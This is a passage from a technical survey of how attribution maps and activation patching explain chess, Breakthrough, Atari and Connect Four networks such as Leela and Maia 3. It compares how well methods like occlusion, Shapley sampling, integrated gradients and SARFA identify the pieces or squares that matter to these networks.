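| Method | Level: highest removed | Level: lowest removed | Favourable: highest removed | Favourable: lowest removed | Average gap, in points |
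|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 31% | 46% | 50% | 91% | 15 |
| LIME | 34% | 55% | 51% | 91% | 20 |
| Shapley sampling | 38% | 58% | 51% | 90% | 22 |
| Gradient | 49% | 52% | 66% | 91% | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% | 56% | 91% | 12 |
| GradientShap | 36% | 54% | 57% | 91% | 19 |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% | 51% | 91% | 14 |

Occlusion is another name for deletion. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. GradientShap averages integrated gradients over several baselines. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network instead of gradients.

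In the favourable group, removing the highest-ranked piece eliminated most of the player's advantage for every method except the plain gradient, while removing the lowest-ranked piece did not reduce it. Unlike in chess, this difference can't be due to material, because all pieces are alike and each removal takes exactly one.

The outcome is also partly independent of the map, because the maps explain the network's value, whereas the win rates come from games played with search. A value of 0.67 should mean the player wins about 83% of games, but the player won 74%.

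The test is still partly circular for occlusion, which ranks highest the piece whose removal lowers the network's value most. The test then starts a game from the board without that piece. This may be why occlusion produced the largest drop in wins, with LIME, Shapley sampling and DeepLIFT close behind. If the lowest-ranked piece is used as the control, Shapley sampling and LIME score highest and occlusion falls to fourth.

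The plain gradient ranks last on both measures. In level positions, removing the piece it ranked highest had about the same effect as removing the piece it ranked lowest, as one would expect if the gradient at a piece is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

The gap would probably be smaller, however, if the control were a randomly chosen piece, because the lowest-ranked piece is the one that the map ranks as least useful. In level positions, removing the piece that Shapley sampling ranked lowest even raised the player's win rate from 51% to 58%. If the nine groups were of similar size, a difference of seven points is too large to be chance. Pálsson suggests in his thesis, without testing it, that the removal may save the player from zugzwang, where every available move does harm. The piece may also have been blocking its own side, since a piece can move straight ahead only onto an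 empty square.

### Removing several pieces

In another test, Pálsson and Björnsson started from positions where the player to move was a slight favourite. They removed that player's pieces one at a time, beginning with the one the attribution method ranked lowest, and replayed the game after each removal. With a good ranking, the win rate should stay up for as long as possible. LIME and Shapley sampling clearly did best, while occlusion and gradient times input did notably worse than the rest.

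Redundancy would explain why occlusion did well when one piece was removed but badly when many were. Occlusion ranks both pieces of a redundant pair near the bottom, so the procedure removes both early, and the attack they support fails. LIME and Shapley sampling rank such pairs higher. Pálsson and Björnsson did not check whether redundant pairs caused their result.

Another test left the board untouched. It used the score each method had given the winning piece four half-moves before that piece reached the far side. LIME and Shapley sampling tended to score it high, and occlusion scored it lowest. Redundancy may play a part here too, because a player about to win often has a second way to do it. The chess equivalent would be to check the score of the piece that later gives mate. That would miss pieces like the bishop on d3 in the queen sacrifice position, which never moves but makes the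 mate possible.

In their last test, Pálsson and Björnsson trained another model to predict a piece's score from eight simple facts about it, such as its row and whether another piece supported it. They then used Shapley values to measure how much each fact contributed to the prediction. The row contributed most for all three methods they show, with about 36% of the total for occlusion, 65% for Shapley sampling and 66% for integrated gradients. Support from another piece contributed very little.

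It makes sense that the network values advanced pieces, since the aim is to reach the last row. But if the row determines most of the score, a rule that always flags the most advanced piece might do nearly as well as the maps. The experiment did not include that rule as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the maps add to it.

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) runs the opposite test in Connect Four, keeping the flagged pieces and hiding the colours of the others. The agent plays seeing the colours of only the half of the pieces that a method scores highest. The better a method is at picking out the crucial pieces, the more slowly the agent's win rate falls as more information is hidden. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did worst. The paper suggests this may be because the noisy copies are not valid boards, a weakness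 that integrated gradients shares.

The Breakthrough ranking probably applies to some extent to Leela's older convolutional networks, which have a similar structure and the same two outputs. It is a weaker guide to the current transformers, and it does not apply to Stockfish as a whole, because the gradient methods cannot be run through its search. The size of the drop, from 90% to about 50%, doesn't carry over to chess, because chess pieces differ in value, most positions have more pieces, and many games end in draws. The experiment also covered only maps of evaluations, so it didn't test SARFA, which maps a particular move.

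### Checkmates, where the rules fix the answer

The rules of chess determine which pieces a checkmate depends on. Mücke and Pfahler used this in their 2022 paper *Check Mate* to build a benchmark of 30 million positions from Lichess games. A third of the positions are checkmate, a third are check, and the rest are neither. In the checkmates, they marked every piece whose removal would end the mate. These are the attackers, the pieces that guard escape squares or protect the attackers, and the king's own pieces that block its way out.

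They trained a convolutional network with about 783,000 parameters to sort positions into the three classes. It correctly classified 99.02% of 10,000 positions it had not trained on. They then made maps of its decisions, took the largest absolute score for each square across the twelve piece planes, and compared the result with the marked pieces.

The gradient-based maps miss two essential pawns in one position, where Black's queen on h5 mates the white king on h3. All four published maps of this position clearly highlight the king and queen, but none gives a high score to Black's pawn on f4, which guards g3, or White's pawn on g2, which blocks the king's escape. If either pawn is removed, the position is no longer mate. The researchers suggest that a queen close to a king is simply a common sign of mate. It is not obvious from one example whether the fault lies in the maps or the network,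 but the results for all the mates help to answer this.

| Method, on checkmates | Euclidean distance | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 10.22 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 4.85 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.78 | 0.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 29.27 | 0.39 |
| Guided GradCAM, last layer | 11.70 | 0.40 |
| Guided GradCAM, first layer | 3.01 | 0.41 |
| Plain gradient | 14.17 | 0.53 |

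Lower is better in both columns, but occlusion does well only on correlation distance. Euclidean distance depends on the size of the scores, so a map that ranks every piece correctly still does badly if its scores run up to 7 while the marked squares count as 1. Correlation distance, usually defined as one minus the correlation, does not depend on their size. Occlusion matches the rules closely, with a correlation of about 0.95.

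Mücke and Pfahler conclude that Guided GradCAM, a combination of GradCAM and guided backpropagation, comes closest to the rule-based explanations overall. Their results are weak evidence for this. For positions without check, the rule-based explanation marks every square the enemy controls, and the first-layer version of Guided GradCAM has an average distance of 5.48. A blank map would get the same distance if the enemy controlled 30 squares, because √30 is 5.48. The largest error on any square averages 1.00 for this version, and the table gives no correlation, as would happen if some maps had the same score everywhere. The method probably did well on these positions because its maps were almost empty. On the mates, a blank map would have a distance of 2.24 if five pieces were marked, which is lower than that of any method in the table.

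Occlusion's near-perfect correlation is partly circular, since removal also defines which pieces are marked. It mainly shows that the network has learned the rule well enough to apply it to boards with a piece missing. The network's output therefore evidently depends on pieces like the two pawns, so a gradient map that leaves them pale is wrong about this network, at least as a prediction of what happens when they are removed. The gradient-based methods' correlations with the marked pieces range from 0.47 to 0.72.

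Every method with a reported correlation agrees less with the rules for checks than for mates, though the plain gradient only slightly less. For positions without check, the correlations are all close to zero. Many of the marked squares in these two classes are empty, and the marks are only one of several valid explanations, as the researchers say. These results are therefore weak evidence about the maps.

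Leela's input also contains planes with one cell per square, so the failure of gradients here is a reason to distrust them on Leela. But this task is far easier than Leela's, because recognizing a mate on the board requires looking no more than one move ahead, while a policy or value depends on what may happen many moves later. The benchmark also has no correct answers for quiet positions, where players disagree about which pieces matter.

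### Why the replacement matters

Neither of these studies tested SARFA, but Huber and colleagues tested it on four Atari games. Their test starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the total, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly. The score is the area under the curve of that output, averaged over 1,000 game states. They avoided removing the most important pixels because perturbation maps are made in almost the same way.

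The Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage were measured separately. The advantage was estimated as that Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. The screen was covered in two ways, with black and with random pixel values.

When the cover was black, occlusion was much better than SARFA at finding what determined the Q-value, scoring 3.08 to SARFA's 0.83 in Pac-Man. SARFA was best at finding what determined the advantage in three of the four games, all except Breakout. This supports the idea behind SARFA's specificity term. The Pac-Man maps illustrate this idea, because the other methods often highlighted the score display, which indicates how well the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. The display plays much the same role as White's idle queen in the bishop example.

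SARFA also passed the researchers' check with randomised weights. The blur-based maps had depended too little on the output layer, but they depended on it far more once the researchers scored only the chosen action instead of all actions. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of the blur-based method.

SARFA's advantage disappeared when the type of cover changed. The next table gives the areas for the advantage, with SARFA's own maps made by either blacking out or blurring small circles. The "random map" column is for pixels ranked at random.

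| Game | Black cover: SARFA, black | Black cover: SARFA, blur | Black cover: random map | Random cover: SARFA, black | Random cover: SARFA, blur | Random cover: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.40 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

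SARFA maps made with black circles were by far the best of the three when the test also used black, but with random cover they did worse than a random ranking in every game. The differences exceed the noise in Pac-Man and Frostbite, but not in Breakout or Space Invaders. Blurred SARFA maps show the opposite pattern. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes the benchmark by calling SARFA one of the two best approaches. That is correct only for the choice of action, and only if the map and the test replace pixels in compatible ways.

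Pac-Man has a black background, so covering an object with black is like taking a piece off a chessboard. Covering it with random pixels is closer to putting something else in its place. A SARFA map of Stockfish is always made by deletion, so the Atari result suggests that it might do well in a deletion test and badly when the experimenter moves or swaps the flagged pieces. That result may not carry over to chess, because chess has a limited number of legal replacements, each of which gives a real position, and because the Atari agents, unlike Stockfish, act without search. The difference between explaining a choice and explaining an evaluation should carry over, since it follows from how Q-values work in any game.

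### What exists for Stockfish and Leela

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a confirmation rate for the pieces flagged by maps of Stockfish or Leela. Puri and colleagues show their maps of the agent they call LeelaZero only as example figures, and Spinnato illustrates his Shapley maps with positions he selected. The same is true of much work on game-playing agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps in this field as mainly exploratory, and most of the studies it reviews propose a new kind of map or an agent with maps built in.

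One machine could run such a test in just over two days, so computing time is not the obstacle. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between flagged and unflagged pieces, with rates near 45%, requires roughly 400 positions. At seven and a half minutes per position, the SARFA maps would take 50 hours. For each position, the experimenter then moves one flagged piece and one control piece, and runs two searches on each altered board, one free and one restricted to the old move. These 1,600 searches would take less than half an hour.

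Researchers have recently put more effort into testing written explanations. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) examines whether a language model's move can be recovered from its explanation. Its controls include the position without the explanation, the explanation without the position, and a random explanation. The paper treats recovery as a proxy for faithfulness, not direct evidence of what the model computed. The same controls would suit attribution maps, with a map that shades only the moving piece as an additional control.

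Press and Golubev also tested their motifs by building simple evaluators from ten motifs each. They fitted each evaluator to Stockfish's evaluations of 200,000 positions, then checked whether it rated the continuation of Stockfish's best move above that of a weaker one. Sets of motifs that held up better on new positions agreed with Stockfish more often. This test doesn't work directly on an attribution map, because a knight's score on one board doesn't predict anything about another board. Someone first has to turn the map into a general claim, such as that the engine prefers a certain move whenever a knight guards a certain square.

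The strongest experiments on Leela itself, such as those by Jenner and colleagues and in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, change values inside the network rather than the pieces on the board. They provide causal evidence about particular squares and internal features, but they don't measure how often the pieces shaded by a published map matter.

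## Squares that matter inside Leela, including empty ones

An empty square can decide a game. It may be an escape square, like h7 in the invented position with the queen sacrifice on e8, or part of an open line, like the e-file in the same position. It may also be the target of a later move, like h4 in the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6. Deletion maps give no score to empty squares.

### Putting a piece on an empty square

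An experimenter could score an empty square by adding a piece to it. In *A Computer Game Decision Interpretation Method Based on Salient Features*, Feng and Li (2023) credit Liu, Zhang and Diao with obtaining more comprehensive maps in 2021 by also analysing blank regions. Feng and Li explain a program that plays Surakarta, an Indonesian board game. They count empty points among its features, but all seven features highlighted in their worked example are pieces.

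Deleting a piece can be done in only one way, but an empty square can be filled in up to ten, since each side has five types of piece besides the king. The choice can reverse the result, as it does for h7 in the position with the queen sacrifice:

| Piece added on h7 | Does the queen sacrifice still work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Black pawn | Yes | The pawn fills the escape square |
| Black knight | No | The knight can go to f8 and block the rook's check |
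| White pawn | No legal test | Black's king would be in check on White's turn |

Adding a black pawn on h7 gives that square a score of zero, although h7 is the square the bishop has to guard. Adding a black knight there gives it a high score because of f8. Any piece added on e5 makes the queen's move illegal, so e5 has no defined score. Covering all 48 empty squares would take up to 480 extra boards, and the map would then need a rule for combining up to ten scores per square.

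### Copying one square's values between two runs

Leela's transformer offers another route, through the 768 internal values that it keeps for each square. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test which squares' values the network's choice of move depends on. The procedure for one puzzle is:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability, p, of the right move.
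2. Make a slightly altered position in which that move is no longer good. Run the network on it and store all its internal values.
3. Run the network on the original position again, but stop after one layer and overwrite the values of one square with the stored values for that square.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and record the new probability, p′, of the right move.
5. Repeat for every square and every layer.

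The effect of the copying is the drop in the log odds of the right move:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

A drop of 1.88 in log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. A move at 58% is still the most likely one, so a large drop can leave the network's top move unchanged.

### Choosing the puzzles and the alterations

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a network is unlikely to solve by simple rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them with a much smaller Leela network of 390,000 parameters. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, or if the large network gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

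Their program generated a few hundred altered versions of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept versions in which the large network's probability for the right move fell below 10% while the small network's output hardly changed. From these it chose the version that changed the small network's move probabilities least. A version with an added pawn attacking the sacrificed piece would usually fail this test, because it changes even a weak network's output.

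This selection makes the experiment sensitive to what the large network has learned beyond the small one, but it also makes the sample unusual. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. This is because so many of the selected puzzles begin with a sacrifice.

### Which squares had large effects

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the position is altered on h6, and in an early layer copying the values on h6 has the largest effect. In the middle layers, copying the values on h4 has the largest effect, and in the late layers it is g6, the square the knight moves to immediately.

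The averages over all the puzzles show the same pattern. In layer 10 (the layers are numbered 0 to 14), copying the values on the target square of the solver's second move lowers the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. The control is demanding because it takes the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the solver's two moves. These maxima average only 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

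The large effects at the start and end of the network are less informative than the effect in the middle layers, because they follow from how the test and the network are built. At the start, the altered square holds the only difference between the two positions. At the end, the network computes each move's score from the values on the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches, so the first move's target square is bound to matter.

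These averages do not isolate empty squares. Jenner and colleagues divided the puzzles by where the opponent's reply lands, not by whether the target of the solver's second move was empty. If that move is a capture, its target may already hold an enemy piece. The h4 example shows that an empty square can have a large effect, but not how often one does.

### The evidence for look-ahead

Two further experiments support the idea that the network uses the later move when choosing the first one. Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the later move's target square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight connecting these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

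Leela also has heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles with a longer solution, stopping the heads that match the later move's piece from drawing information from that move's target square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes what the piece would do once it reached that square.

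The results are strong evidence that information about a later move affects the first move in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. The filter excluded quiet positions, so the results don't establish how much look-ahead contributes there. The effects were generally weaker in the minority of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square.

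### Patching and maps of the input

Activation patching before the first layer can be equivalent to deleting a piece. Suppose the altered position differs from the original only in lacking one pawn. The retrained network does not use earlier boards, so copying that pawn's square before the first layer gives it exactly the altered position, and the result is the pawn's deletion effect. Copying a square that is empty in both positions changes nothing at that stage, because its input is the same in both. It can have an effect only after a layer of attention, when its values can depend on the missing pawn.

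| | Deletion map | Integrated gradients | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One piece on the board | All inputs together, in small steps | One square's values after one layer |
| Baseline | The board without that piece | An all-zero or average input | A second, similar position |
| Squares that can score | Occupied ones, except the kings' | Occupied ones, and empty ones if the baseline has pieces there | All 64, in each layer |

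Plain gradients need no baseline, but at an empty square they estimate the effect of adding a piece. A patching score at h4 instead measures the effect of information the network had already stored there.

That score doesn't identify the pieces the information came from, however, as an attribution map is meant to. Jenner and colleagues did not compare their patching results with an attribution map, but the two methods could be combined. Suppose a map of the network shades White's rook in the h4 puzzle. An experimenter could delete the rook, store the network's internal values, and copy only the h4 values into the run on the original position. If this produced most of the loss that deleting the rook causes, the rook would matter mainly through h4. If it produced hardly any, the map might still be right about the rook, but the rook's effect would run through other squares.

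### Where patching misleads

The altered position determines what patching can find. Anything the same in both positions, such as a king's shelter that the alteration leaves untouched, has the same internal values in both runs, so patching cannot highlight it. Two reasonable alterations of one puzzle can therefore highlight different squares. The patched run also combines values from two positions, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

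Backup pathways are the internal equivalent of two bishops guarding the same square. If the network stores the same fact on two squares and needs only one of them, overwriting either one does nothing. The direction of the copying then matters, as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead*, the blog post by the developer of lczerolens, explains in general terms. Copying altered values into the original run, as Jenner and colleagues did, tests whether the original values were necessary. Copying original values into the altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right move. An invented case with two squares shows how far the tests can diverge:

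| The later layers need | Altered value of one square copied into the original run | Original value of one square copied into the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either square | Right move stays | Right move returns |
| Both squares | Right move disappears | Right move does not return |

If either of two squares is enough, a study that restores the right move will credit both, although the network needs only one of them. Jenner and colleagues test in the other direction, which can miss a square that has a backup. This doesn't undermine their positive result for the later target square, but it makes the small effect of most other squares weaker evidence that those squares hold nothing useful.

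A drop in log odds can also come from information that the experimenter adds. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz noticed that other squares often gain importance in the last layer, and that these are usually the target squares of the move the network prefers in the altered position. Copying their values boosts that move, so the right move loses probability.

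### Longer lines and overridden solutions

Cruz extended the patching to the solver's third and fourth moves. The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured on the square the solver had moved to and the solver then played elsewhere, and weak when the solver moved to the square the opponent had just reached. This ordering held for the solver's second and third moves and, less consistently, for the fourth, where the effects were small.

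Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which it was divided between two first moves. Overwriting the target square of the rival line's second move often raised the odds of the main line's first move. This is consistent with the network comparing two continuations, but the published results are for groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles. Small trained probes could read the target squares of the opponent's moves from the network's internal values, but patching those squares had no clear effect. The network may not use that information directly, or it may store it in several places. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

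Even a square with a large effect doesn't determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the values from each layer of the same network into its final, move-selecting part to see which move it would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the full network played another. When they repeated the patching on these puzzles, they again found large effects on the target square of the solver's second move. In one case, cutting the L12H12 connection lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the later move was influencing a first move that the network rejected anyway.

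Sandmann and colleagues attribute the rejections to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they shifted the internal values against one such preference, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than release suppressed solutions. The overall share solved on that set rose modestly, from 88.6% to 92.4%, and the network failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

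*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* extracts interpretable features from BT4, a newer Leela network, which allow tests at a finer scale than whole squares. Some features track squares instead of pieces. One responds to squares that the mover's bishop can reach, a rule that fitted 98.7% of its sampled activations. In one position, BT4 gave only 28.8% to a queen capture on h7 that mates at once, and 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7. By suppressing individual features, the researchers traced the low figure for the mating move to an excessive weight on defence connected with White's g2 pawn. This is a single case, but the cause is specific enough to test again.

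### Knight forks in Maia 3

Maia 3 is a transformer that imitates human players at a chosen rating and, like Leela, keeps a separate list of internal values for each square. *Chessformer* (2026) describes some of Maia 3's learned features based on the boards where they are most active. One marks the square where a pawn can advance to attack an enemy bishop, and another marks an empty square next to a rook in the corner. These descriptions are only correlational.

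A series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum, illustrates why the distinction matters. The posts study knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. To find out where the network recognises a fork, Litman, in *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, decoded the move's score after each step of the computation. He recorded how often it first crossed a threshold right after the attention step of layer 5, and repeated this on edited boards:

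| Move | Share crossing the threshold at that step |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Same move, queen removed, so only a check | 70% |
| Same move, king relocated, so only an attack on the queen | 32% |
| Same move, attacking neither | 6% |
| Network's second-best move | 18% |

The edits show that the check contributes more than the attack on the queen, but not which part of layer 5 is responsible or whether the network would play differently without it.

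To test for a causal role, Litman removed the output of one attention head at a time. Removing head 5 of layer 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average, compared with at most 0.14 for any other head in that layer. The fork was no longer the preferred move in 62 of 100 positions. The head therefore matters for knight forks, which suggested that it might be a fork detector.

The next post, *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, rejects that description. All the earlier tests had used knight moves. When a pawn forked the king and queen, removing the head changed the move's score by only +0.10. For other knight moves, removing it lowered the scores of good attacking moves by 0.67 and raised those of bad quiet moves by 0.78. The post concludes that the head is a "knight move auditor" that supports real threats and suppresses pointless moves.

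Part of this second description may come from how the post selects moves. It calls the network's top choice "good" and a move that the network ranks low and gives at most 2% "bad". Any head that affects the scores of knight moves will tend to raise the network's favourites and lower the moves it rejects. A separate test avoids this problem by using knight moves that attack something defended or worthless. Removing the head raised the scores of such attacks on a queen by 0.56 and lowered those on a pawn by 0.11. This supports the claim that the head lowers the scores of empty threats to a queen, but the broader label is less certain.

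The layer where a computation takes place can also shift with the rating setting, even though the weights stay fixed. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each attention head in turn at each rating setting from 700 to 2500. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by how much its removal changed the move's score. For knight forks, this average depth rose by 0.88 layers from the lowest setting to the highest. For the network's best alternative move in positions with a knight fork, it rose by 0.29, so some of the shift is not specific to forks. A map of important layers made at one rating may therefore be wrong for the same network at another.
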